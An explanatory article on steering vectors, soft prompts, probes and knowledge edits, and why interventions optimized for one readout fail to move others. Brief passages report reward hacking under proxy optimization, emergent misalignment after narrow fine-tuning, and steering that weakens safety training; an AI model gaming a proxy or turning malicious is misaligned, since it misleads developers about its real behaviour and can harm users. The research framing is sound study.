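# Interventions on language models that are optimized for one measure and fail on the others

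## Interventions, readouts and what counts as a readout-specific artifact

An intervention on a language model is a deliberate change to its input, activations or weights that aims to change something the model believes or does. For example, developers intervene to replace an outdated fact or to stop a model from flattering its users. Most methods pick one measure of the desired change and adjust something until that measure improves. Often, other measures of the same change don't improve. After an intervention, a model may pick "I am not sure" on a quiz but still guess confidently in conversation, and a researcher who looked only at the quiz would report a success.

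A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of one, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern this computation, and large models have billions of them. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of adapting a trained model by where they act. Fine-tuning, which is further training, changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes between input and output.

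### How the tools work

Activations are the intermediate results of a model's computation. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector, usually a list of thousands of numbers, that represents the text so far. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury et al., 2026) describes the residual stream as the representation that passes from layer to layer, and researchers mostly read and alter activations there. When a model reads "The capital of Australia is", the vector at the last position has to carry whatever the later layers need to produce "Canberra". A researcher can copy that vector or change it before the next layer runs.

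A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to record activations on two contrasting sets of texts, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. For example, subtracting the average for confident replies from the average for replies that express doubt should give a vector v that points toward doubt. The model then runs with each activation h replaced by h + αv, where α sets the strength. The weights don't change, so removing the vector restores the original model. The same vector can have different effects in different contexts because later layers process the sum, not v alone.

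Soft prompts act on a model's input. The model normally starts by turning each token into a vector, but a soft prompt supplies the vectors directly. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed such vectors before the user's text and trained them by gradient descent without changing the model's weights. For a model with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt five tokens long has only 20,480 adjustable numbers. Someone might train one on a thousand film reviews until the model labels each as positive or negative. The vectors need not correspond to any words. Replacing each with its nearest token gives gibberish that no longer works, according to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025).

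A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect a property from a model's activations. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number in the activation by a learned coefficient and add up the results. To build an uncertainty probe, a researcher could record activations on a thousand questions, note which ones the model answers wrongly, and fit coefficients that make the sum high on those. A probe doesn't change the model by itself, but it becomes part of an intervention when someone trains the model, or a steering vector, to push the probe's score up or down. The fact that a probe can decode a property does not mean that the model relies on it (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026).

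A knowledge edit is a targeted change meant to replace one fact a model holds with another. If a firm has moved its head office from Leeds to Cardiff, the edit should make the model complete "The firm's head office is in" with "Cardiff" and leave everything else unchanged. The editing method ROME and its successors MEMIT and AlphaEdit rely on a search that disturbs activations in different parts of the network and measures how recall of the fact changes. They then alter the weights of the layers where the fact seems to be stored.

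Optimizing any of these means choosing one number, the objective, and following its gradient, which lists how much the objective would change if each adjustable quantity changed slightly. The computer shifts every quantity a little in the direction that improves the objective, recomputes the gradient, and repeats, often for thousands of steps. Depending on the method, the adjustable quantities are the entries of the steering vector, the vectors of the soft prompt, the coefficients of the probe, or the model's own weights. In Lester and colleagues' method, the objective is the probability of the correct answer Y given the soft prompt P and the user's text X, and only P is adjusted.

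When an answer runs to several tokens, researchers normally score it by teacher forcing. They feed the model the correct preceding words and ask how probable it makes the next one:

Pr(Y | P, X) = Pr(y₁ | P, X) × Pr(y₂ | P, X, y₁) × Pr(y₃ | P, X, y₁, y₂) × …

Teacher forcing gives the model the correct preceding words at each step, so an answer can score well even if the model would not produce it when writing freely. More generally, the gradient reflects only what the objective measures, and a model can usually be changed in many ways that affect one measure but not others.

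### One behavior, four readouts

A readout is one way of measuring a belief or behavior. In a hypothetical example, a model asked when a minor bridge opened confidently names a year, whether or not it knows the answer. Its developers want it to admit when it does not know, so they collect questions it cannot answer and use four ways of checking whether it admits uncertainty.

Developers can give the model a quiz, follow each question with "Do you know the answer? (A) Yes (B) No", and compare the probabilities of the tokens A and B. The result depends partly on the answer encoding, which is how the possible answers are presented and labeled, for instance which one is labeled A. Developers can also let the model reply in its own words and have a person or a second model grade whether the reply expresses doubt. These are two separate readouts even when the question is the same. Wang, Ma and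 colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that the option with the highest first-token probability is not always the one the model chooses in its written answer.

The third readout is the score of an uncertainty probe. A probe score and a one-word answer can come from the same run of the model, as in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), so a difference between them cannot come from a difference in the input. For the fourth readout, the developers give the model a search tool and record whether it looks up the answer before replying. To compare all four on the same scale, they calculate the percentage of questions on which each readout is "uncertain".

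The developers now optimize a steering vector to raise the probability of "(B) No". The quiz is the trained readout, the one the intervention was optimized to move. The other three are held-out readouts, which measure the same behavior but played no part in optimizing or selecting the intervention. If the developers make twenty vectors and keep the one with the best free-text grades, the free-text grade is no longer held out, even though they didn't optimize any of the vectors for it.

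Suppose the quiz score rises from 20% to 90%, the free-text grade from 15% to 20% and the probe from 30% to 34%, while the model still looks things up on 10% of questions. The transfer ratio is the shift in a held-out readout divided by the shift in the trained readout, here the quiz. The ratio is 5/70, or 0.07, for the free text, 0.06 for the probe and zero for looking things up. This is a readout-specific artifact, meaning a change that moves the trained readout without a matching change in other readouts of the same belief or behavior. The model does now pick the letter B, but the developers were wrong about what that choice means.

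Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistic that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people optimize for the statistic. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, describes four ways this can happen. Two of them closely fit interventions optimized for one measure. Either the statistic and the goal were imperfectly correlated from the start, or hard optimization moves the system outside the range where they were correlated.

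Readouts can disagree before anyone intervenes, so a change can count as "matching" even if the transfer ratio is not 1. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model accepted a yearly tax of $3,000 in every yes-or-no vote, though its median answers to an open question about the highest acceptable tax were between $575 and $1,650. A fairer standard is the ratio in the unmodified model, which the developers can measure by comparing questions it can answer with questions it cannot. If the quiz shows 40 points more uncertainty on the unanswerable questions and the look-up rate is 20 points higher, the natural ratio is 0.5, and the steering vector should produce a ratio close to that. If the look-up rate does not differ at all, it is not a working readout of uncertainty in this model, and its failure to change under steering is only weak evidence that the vector's effect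 is specific to the quiz.

### Telling an artifact from other failures

An intervention can have other problems, which need different remedies. It may overfit, working on the prompts the developers trained it on but not on new ones. It may have side effects on other behaviors. Or it may be weak, moving every readout in the right direction but only a little. The table gives invented shifts, in percentage points, for each case. It averages the three held-out readouts to save space, but in practice one should look at each separately.

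| Outcome | Quiz, training questions | Quiz, new questions | Held-out readouts, training questions | Held-out readouts, new questions | Free-text doubt on questions the model can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended change | 70 | 66 | 57 | 54 | 2 |
| Readout-specific artifact | 70 | 66 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Overfitting | 70 | 8 | 57 | 6 | 1 |
| Side effect | 70 | 66 | 57 | 54 | 45 |
| Weak change | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

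The test for overfitting changes the inputs but keeps the same readout. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built vectors under one set of instructions to the model, applied them under another, and compared their effect with that of a vector built for the new instructions. They measured both effects by the gap between the scores of two answer options. A readout-specific artifact would pass this test, because a vector that makes the model prefer the letter B would also do so on new quizzes. Detecting the artifact requires a different readout on the same inputs. An intervention can fail both tests, in which case its effect appears only with the original inputs and readout.

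To detect side effects, the developers have to measure other behaviors, and those closest to the target behavior are the most informative. A model that now expresses doubt about the capital of France is worse than before, even though it has moved on all four readouts. Less closely related behaviors can also get worse. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) is about vectors that have their intended effect but also weaken a model's safety training. Ostermann and colleagues list "generalization" and "specificity" among their criteria for judging an adaptation method, and these correspond roughly to the absence of overfitting and of side effects. Neither criterion rules out a readout-specific artifact, because a steering vector can generalize to every quiz and leave other behaviors unchanged without affecting the model's uncertainty.

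A weak change is easy to confuse with an artifact, since in both cases the held-out readouts barely move. If the intervention has a strength setting, developers can tell the two apart by turning it up. Tan and colleagues ran each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and used the slope of the fitted line to measure how well steering worked. They did this for one readout, but developers can do it for all four. A weak change makes all the lines slope upward, in roughly the proportions the yardstick predicts, while an artifact makes one line steep and leaves the rest flat. Many knowledge edits have no strength setting, so developers can only use more questions. With 100 questions in each of two independent samples, a rise from 20% to 26% is about the size of its own standard error, so a transfer ratio computed from it is mostly noise.

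### What "it really changed" can mean

None of the four readouts is the behavior itself. Looking the answer up seems to come closest, since it is something the model does rather than reports, but a model may search simply because a search tool is available. A grader may reward stock hedging phrases, a probe may respond to rare names in the question, and a quiz answer may reflect a bias toward one letter. Uncertainty is what psychologists call a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same term to the capabilities of language models.

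Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test is a "trait-method unit", whose score reflects both the trait and the way it is measured. In one of their examples, which uses 1934 data on schoolchildren, the method mattered far more than the trait: classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the same classmates' ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske reserved "reliability" for agreement between measurements made in very similar ways and "validity" for agreement between those made in very different ways, with a continuum in between.

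We can check whether an intervention really made the intended change by seeing whether several measurements, each liable to go wrong for a different reason, moved together by about the expected amounts. A second quiz with new wording adds little, because a bias toward the letter B would distort both quizzes. The look-up rate adds much more. It also helps to include a measurement that should not move. If the developers ask "Is this question about a bridge? (A) Yes (B) No" and the model's answers drift toward B there as well, the 70 points came from a bias toward B.

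Agreement between readouts is strong evidence but not proof, and disagreement has more than one explanation. One is that the construct may have separate components. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence and the confidence in its token probabilities each carry some separate information about whether it will decline to answer. If a steering vector changes only stated confidence, the developers may have changed one real component of what they had loosely called uncertainty. They should claim only that, because the effect would still be an artifact relative to a claim about uncertainty as a whole.

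Agreement between readouts also loses its value as evidence if the developers train for it. A multi-readout objective rewards moving several readouts of one belief or behavior together, so a preference for one answer letter scores much lower on it. But every readout in the objective becomes a trained readout, so the developers need another, with different sources of error, to check whether the combined objective worked.

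## Why moving one readout leaves the others free

In the bridge example, the quiz score rose by 70 points and the free-text grade by only 5. The geometry of the simple linear model below illustrates why such results should be common. Language models are not linear, and the numbers here come from assumptions rather than measurements. But the linear model is small enough to show what each assumption contributes, and researchers have tested several of the assumptions on real language models.

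### One trained readout

An activation h is a vector of H numbers. We assume that every readout is a weighted sum of those numbers, as a linear probe is, so readout i has the value w_i · h, where w_i is its vector of weights. We scale each w_i to length 1 to put all readouts on a common scale. An intervention adds a vector δ to h, which shifts readout i by w_i · δ.

Moving readout 1 by one unit requires only that w_1 · δ = 1. If H is 4,096, δ can still vary in 4,095 dimensions without affecting readout 1. Unless the two readouts lie along the same line, some δ moves readout 1 by one unit and readout 2 by zero, and another moves readout 1 by one unit and readout 2 by minus fifty. Both changes get the same score on the objective.

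*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a similar argument about a language model's output as a whole. A small intervention δ shifts the output by approximately Jδ, where the matrix J holds the sensitivity of each output to each number in the activation. If J maps a vector to zero, adding that vector to δ doesn't change the output to first order, so infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent to first order. A probe on the same activations could still respond to the added vector. In experiments on two models and five traits, such as formality, adding random perpendicular vectors changed classifier scores of the generated text by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. This is weak support for the theory, because in thousands of dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any particular readout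 and would barely move it anyway.

More than one δ meets the objective, so the optimization method determines which one is reached. The gradient of w_1 · δ is w_1, so gradient descent that starts from δ = 0 adds a multiple of w_1 at every step and ends at δ = w_1. This is also the smallest δ that works, because a vector shorter than 1 cannot shift readout 1 by a full unit, and a vector of length 1 does so only if it points along w_1.

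Readout 2 then moves by w_2 · w_1, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The transfer ratio in the linear model is this cosine, so the free-text grade's ratio of 0.07 would correspond to two directions 86 degrees apart.

Two readouts can agree closely on ordinary text even if optimizing one barely moves the other. Their agreement depends on how activations vary, but the cosine between them, which determines how much the second moves relative to the first, does not. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along some direction c and of 1 in every other direction. Let two readouts each have a weight of 0.3 on c, with the rest of each vector pointing in a direction of its own. Their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. On ordinary text, variation along c dominates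 both readouts, and they correlate at 0.91. Someone who saw that correlation could reasonably treat one readout as a substitute for the other, but optimizing the first would move the second only 9% as much.

### Several trained readouts

Now suppose that developers train K readouts together, that each has to move by one unit, and that every pair has the same cosine ρ. Gradient descent adds multiples of all K vectors. Since the readouts are interchangeable, each vector ends up with the same coefficient a:

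δ = a(w_1 + w_2 + … + w_K)

Readout 1 gets a shift of a from its own vector and aρ from each of the other K − 1, so it moves by a(1 + (K − 1)ρ). Setting this equal to 1 gives a = 1/(1 + (K − 1)ρ). A further readout of the same kind, which has cosine ρ with each of the trained ones, gets aρ from each of the K vectors:

held-out shift = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

For ρ = 0.2, the held-out readout moves by 0.2 with one trained readout, 0.5 with four, 0.8 with 16 and 0.9 with 36, so each additional trained readout moves it less.

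This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. In test theory, ρ is the reliability of a test, and the formula predicts the reliability of a similar test K times as long. A person's answer to a vocabulary question depends on their vocabulary, but also on quirks of the question. As the test gets longer, the effects of vocabulary add up and the effects of the quirks partly cancel.

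The same thing happens to δ. We can write each readout as a shared direction b plus a private direction u_i, all at right angles to one another:

w_i = √ρ b + √(1 − ρ) u_i

Any two such readouts have cosine ρ. When we add K of them, the parts along b add in full, but the private parts point in different directions, so their combined length grows only as √K. The share of δ's squared length along b is again Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ). At ρ = 0.2, the private parts make up 80% of the squared length with one trained readout and 20% with sixteen.

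None of this helps if ρ is zero, because the formula then gives zero for every K. With sixteen trained readouts, each would move by one unit and δ would be four times as long as with one, but a seventeenth, untrained readout would not move. This pattern would give developers reason to doubt that their readouts measure one behavior, or at least that the behavior corresponds to a direction at the layer where they intervened.

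### A flaw that the trained readouts share

The formula depends on what the readouts have in common, which need not be the behavior. If sixteen quizzes all list "No" as option B, they share a sensitivity to the letter B as well as to uncertainty. Suppose half of ρ comes from the behavior b and half from a common flaw e:

w_i = √(ρ/2) b + √(ρ/2) e + √(1 − ρ) u_i

Two of these readouts still have cosine ρ, so the previous calculation holds for them. A readout that tracks the behavior equally well but lacks the flaw has a cosine of only ρ/2 with each trained readout and moves half as far. The free-text grade might be an example, since it involves no letters. The table shows the results for ρ = 0.2.

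| Trained readouts | Length of δ | Shift in a held-out readout with the same flaw | Shift in a held-out readout without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Limit as K grows | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Developers who trained on sixteen quizzes and held out a seventeenth would measure a transfer ratio of 0.8 and probably report a success, but the free-text grade would have moved only half as much as the held-out quiz score. Training on more quizzes can bring the held-out quiz's ratio arbitrarily close to 1, but the free-text grade's ratio never passes 0.5, because the flaw makes up half of what the quizzes share.

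The flaw could also account for more than half of ρ. If it accounted for all of ρ, the seventeenth quiz would still move by 0.8, but the free-text grade would not move at all. The cosines among the quizzes are the same whether the flaw accounts for half of ρ or all of it, so no number of held-out quizzes could distinguish the two cases. Moving a held-out readout from the same family as the trained ones therefore shows only that the intervention generalizes within that family. This is Campbell and Fiske's distinction between reliability and validity, applied to interventions.

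Varying the trained readouts helps more than adding more of them. If the sixteen readouts came from four families of four, and each family had a different flaw, a readout free of all four flaws would move by 0.57 instead of 0.40.

### Two networks with identical behavior

These calculations take ρ as given. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove a result for the extreme case where two directions are related only by chance. They consider two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x) of H numbers and outputs w · φ(x). The second uses a rotated representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and rotated weights, Qᵀw, which cancel the rotation. Any change to the input therefore changes both outputs equally.

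Changes to the representation are different. Adding δ shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). For a given length, the δ that moves the first network most points along w. The transfer ratio is then

R = w · (Qw) / |w|²

which is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy. If Q is a random rotation or reflection, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's H coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/H.

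It follows that R has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/H. Its mean absolute value is about √(2/(πH)), or 0.0125 when H is 4,096. An intervention built for the first network would therefore move the second about one-eightieth as far on average, and in the wrong direction half the time. Gupta and colleagues show that the probability of |R| reaching t is at most 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2), which is less than three in a billion for t = 0.1 and the same H.

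In the linear model, the theorem's second network is equivalent to a second readout with a random direction, because w · (Qδ) = (Qᵀw) · δ. Even if two readouts agree on every input, we can't infer from that whether they will agree after someone changes the representation.

### Readouts inside one language model

Two readouts of one language model should do better than this, because they use the same activations and no arbitrary rotation separates them. Training may also align them, because a model that has to express the same knowledge as a letter, a sentence or a decision to search could work out once what it knows and use the result for all three.

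Moving one readout does not have to leave the others free, though. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes deep linear networks, which have many layers but compute only weighted sums. In these networks, the same function can arise from many different internal representations. Robustness to noise in the inputs still allows representations that have little to do with the task, whereas robustness to noise in the weights favors task-specific ones, which align across networks. It is unclear how strongly training pushes large language models toward such representations. Alignment between models does seem to matter, since Gupta and colleagues' soft prompts mostly failed on independently developed models but worked on fine-tuned versions of the same model.

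Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, come close to testing the cosine rule inside single models. They used three models with 8 to 12 billion weights and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For each concept, they compared the direction that works best as a probe with the usual steering vector, which is the difference between two average activations (the mean difference). The cosine between them was 0.25 to 0.46, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance, so the directions are clearly related but far from identical.

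Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward truthfulness along two directions, the best probe direction and the mean difference. Steering along the probe direction changed the gap between the scores of the true answer and the best false answer by only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the mean difference. They then predicted the effects of 14 directions by assuming that only the part of each push along the mean difference matters. This is the cosine rule, adjusted for how hard one can push in each direction before disturbing unrelated text. The predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.91 or more for every model and concept.

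The cosine rule's individual predictions were less accurate. For truthfulness, it predicted relative effects of 0.38 in Llama and 0.33 in Gemma near the best probe, but the measured effects were 0.21 and 0.64. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, which Sadeghi and Becker attribute largely to differences between the texts used for probing and for steering. The rule seems good at ranking directions but unreliable at predicting the size of an effect, with errors of up to a factor of about two.

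### Is the smallest vector the right assumption?

The cosine rule assumes that optimization finds the shortest δ, which is true for gradient descent from zero in a linear model. But length is a questionable measure of how drastic an intervention is, because a push of one unit is routine in a direction where activations vary widely and abnormal in one where they hardly vary.

We can measure δ relative to natural variation instead. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. The smallest δ by this measure that moves readout 1 by one unit is

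δ = Σw_1 / (w_1 · Σw_1)

Readout 2 then moves by (w_2 · Σw_1)/(w_1 · Σw_1), the slope of the line that predicts readout 2 from readout 1 on ordinary text. In the earlier example, where the two readouts had a correlation of 0.91 and a cosine of 0.09, the held-out readout now shifts by 0.91. An intervention that follows natural variation therefore preserves the relationship between readouts, which the shortest intervention breaks.

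This also helps explain why good probes can be poor steering vectors. An ideal linear probe gives little weight to directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons, so its weights reflect that noise as well as how the concept appears in the activations. Under standard assumptions, multiplying the ideal probe by Σ undoes this adjustment and yields the mean difference. If readout 1 is such a probe, the δ above points along the mean difference, not along the probe. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

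A direction in which activations naturally vary may have little effect on the rest of the network, so natural variation is also an incomplete guide. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to the 128 directions with the greatest capacity to affect later computation. Median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially. Ordinary probes evidently rely partly on directions that predict a concept but have little influence on what the model does.

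### Why large shifts and long optimization can do worse

In the linear model, doubling δ doubles every shift, so the transfer ratio stays the same. Real readouts are only approximately linear, and the approximation is better at some layers than at others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats the last step of the computation, from activations to token probabilities, as roughly linear, and finds that how accessible a concept is to that step predicts how well steering works. Some concepts were present in earlier layers but not accessible to that step, and steering affected them only in late layers.

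The best direction can also vary between inputs. *Curveball Steering* (2026) divides the activations from one dataset into clusters and computes a steering vector for each. These vectors differed substantially from the single vector for the whole dataset. Each w_i would then have to change between regions, and a cosine measured in one region might not hold in another.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured how strongly a model's response to steering curves. A linear model's response would not curve at all. In all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the response curved at least 50 times as strongly in some directions as in others. Only 1% to 5% of a typical steering vector's squared length lay in the most curved directions. Steering along that part alone pushed the first-token readout the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending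 on the combination, though 53% is close to chance. Removing that part barely changed the vector or its effect on the first token, but it improved free-running text in all 25 conditions tested.

Large shifts can also produce activations unlike any the model computed in training, and later layers may handle these badly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this as one hypothesis for why steering fails on many prompts. *Why Steering Works* (2026) presents a mathematical model that assumes the validity of an activation falls as steering strength grows. This assumption would explain why stronger steering can raise a preference score and lower the quality of the text.

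Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a more general account of how correlations fail under optimization. They call a measure a proxy if it correlates with the true goal under ordinary behavior, and they say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true goal worse off than before. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed was a good proxy for short journeys. Optimizing it taught self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, so that vehicles already on the highway moved freely and the rest waited indefinitely. They prove a lower bound on how much the true goal must improve:

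true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations, r is the correlation under ordinary behavior, and χ² measures how far the new distribution of situations lies from the old one. The algebra works for any two quantities, so it also applies to readouts and activations. Suppose activations are normally distributed, r is 0.9, and an intervention shifts the trained readout by one standard deviation while disturbing the activations as little as possible. The bound then guarantees that the held-out readout rises by at least 0.48 standard deviations. If the shift is two standard deviations, the bound no longer guarantees any rise. This is a worst case, and the held-out readout may do much better, but a correlation measured before a large intervention offers little assurance that the held-out readout will rise with the trained one.

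A held-out readout can rise and then fall even when both readouts are linear. Suppose the trained readout has weights (0.8, 0.6), the held-out readout has weights (0.8, −0.6), and the first coordinate of δ cannot exceed 0.8. The cosine between the two readouts is 0.28, so the held-out readout gains 0.28 per unit of length as δ grows along the trained direction. After one unit, the first coordinate reaches its limit, and the optimizer can raise the trained readout further only by increasing the second coordinate. Each unit of that increase adds 0.6 to the trained readout and subtracts 0.6 from the held-out one, so within another half unit the held-out readout is below where it started.

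*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that this mechanism operates when a program learns to maximize a reward. The true reward rises at first if its angle with the proxy is less than 90 degrees, but it may fall once optimization reaches a boundary and has to change direction. Across a wide range of small simulated tasks, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The fall was more likely when the angle was large or the optimization was long.

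They also derived a rule that stops optimization when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below a threshold, which depends on the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule prevented every such fall in their experiments, but using it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task. To apply it to a language model, developers would need to estimate the angle, which they could do only by measuring other readouts.

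### Why a common cause can do better

The linear model can also be too pessimistic. It assumes that δ acts on the same activations that the readouts use. If developers intervene several layers earlier, the layers in between may amplify some directions much more than others.

Suppose again that the readouts have ρ = 0.2, but that one early direction feeds the shared direction b with a gain of 10, while all other directions pass through with a gain of 1. At the early layer, readout i has weights 10√0.2 on the shared direction and √0.8 on its private one. The smallest early intervention that moves readout 1 by one unit now moves readout 2 by 20/20.8, or 0.96, instead of 0.2. The developers trained only readout 1, but the smallest change that moves it acts mainly through the direction it shares with the others. Changes to a model's weights can have the same effect if they alter something that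 many later computations use.

Emergent misalignment may be a case of this. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes keeping the change narrow by penalizing altered behavior in other domains, and using the same penalty to train narrow steering vectors. The difficulty is the reverse of the one in the bridge example, because too many readouts move.

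In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a common cause in the activations. They compared how fine-tuning shifted activations on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts, and found moderate to high overlap. A common cause would produce this overlap, but the overlap alone does not show that the shared part of the shifts is responsible for the behavior.

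*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induces misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but finds that the effect is highly sensitive to minor properties of the data and sees only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. A few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length explained most of the reversal. After the researchers equalized the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Response length can affect every free-text answer a grader sees, so an intervention that changes it could move many readouts together without changing the behavior developers care about.

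## Editing a fact: from the edited prompt to an ordinary question

Most knowledge edits optimize one measure, the probability of the new answer after one prompt. For several years, researchers tested edits under almost the same conditions and found success rates close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked edited models ordinary questions and let them answer in their own words, and success fell to about 39%. Part of the gap comes from the earlier tests, which counted answers the model would not write, and the rest comes from edits that work only under the conditions they were optimized for.

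### How ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit store a fact

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are locate-then-edit methods. They represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which replaces one object at a time.

To choose which layer ROME should edit, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its value from the first run. Restoring the activation at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points.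 Most of the effect at this position came from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately.

A feed-forward block ends by multiplying a vector by a matrix W. ROME treats W as a lookup table, in which the input vector is a key that identifies the subject and the output vector is a value that holds what the model recalls about that subject. ROME computes the key, k*, by averaging the inputs to W at the end of the subject's name across a set of short random texts.

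The next step is to find a value that makes the model give the new answer. ROME overwrites the block's output at the end of the subject's name with a trial vector z, and adjusts z by gradient descent to minimize

L(z) = average over j of [−log Pr(o* | x_j, p)] + D

Here p is the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", o* is the new answer "Paris", and each x_j is a short random text placed before the prompt. D is a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". The trained readout is the probability of "Paris" after one wording of one prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes ROME's goal in the same way. If the new answer has several tokens, the readout is the teacher-forced probability from the first section. The objective does not cover what the model writes after "Paris" or how it responds when instructions come before the prompt.

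Finally, ROME changes W so that the key k* retrieves the optimized value v*:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the edit shifts the output by (v* − Wk*) times the ratio (k*ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), so it also changes the outputs for subjects whose keys resemble the Space Needle's.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended this approach to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, optimizes a vector for each fact in much the same way and then solves for one weight change:

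Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of the new facts, R contains the differences between the desired values and the current ones, and C₀ represents what the layer already stores. ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimizes the squared error (*A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, 2024). MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J.

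*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) changes only the last step, the weight update. It estimates the keys of existing knowledge, K₀, from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, then projects the weight change Δ with a matrix P so that (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, at least approximately. This protects other facts, but the new values still come from maximizing the probability of the new answer.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts, and MEMIT scored 65.7%. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the AlphaEdit experiment and got 99.3%. But an edit succeeds on CounterFact if the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model can pass even if it assigns a higher probability to a third answer, which is the one it would write.

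### The same edits under ordinary question answering

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three widely used question sets. They tested each model only on the questions it had answered wrongly before editing. They applied six editing methods to three open models, making each edit separately on the original model. The methods were ROME; MEMIT; FT-M, which fine-tunes a small part of the model; MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight change; and GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added memory and leave the original weights unchanged.

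The table gives the share of successful edits on QAEdit for two of the models. MEND does not work with Llama 3's architecture.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, customary test | Llama-2-7B, ordinary questions | Llama-3-8B, customary test | Llama-3-8B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.611 | 1.000 | 0.560 |
| MEND | 0.942 | 0.333 | – | – |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 | 0.987 | 0.691 |
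| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.649 |
| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 | 0.910 | 0.121 |
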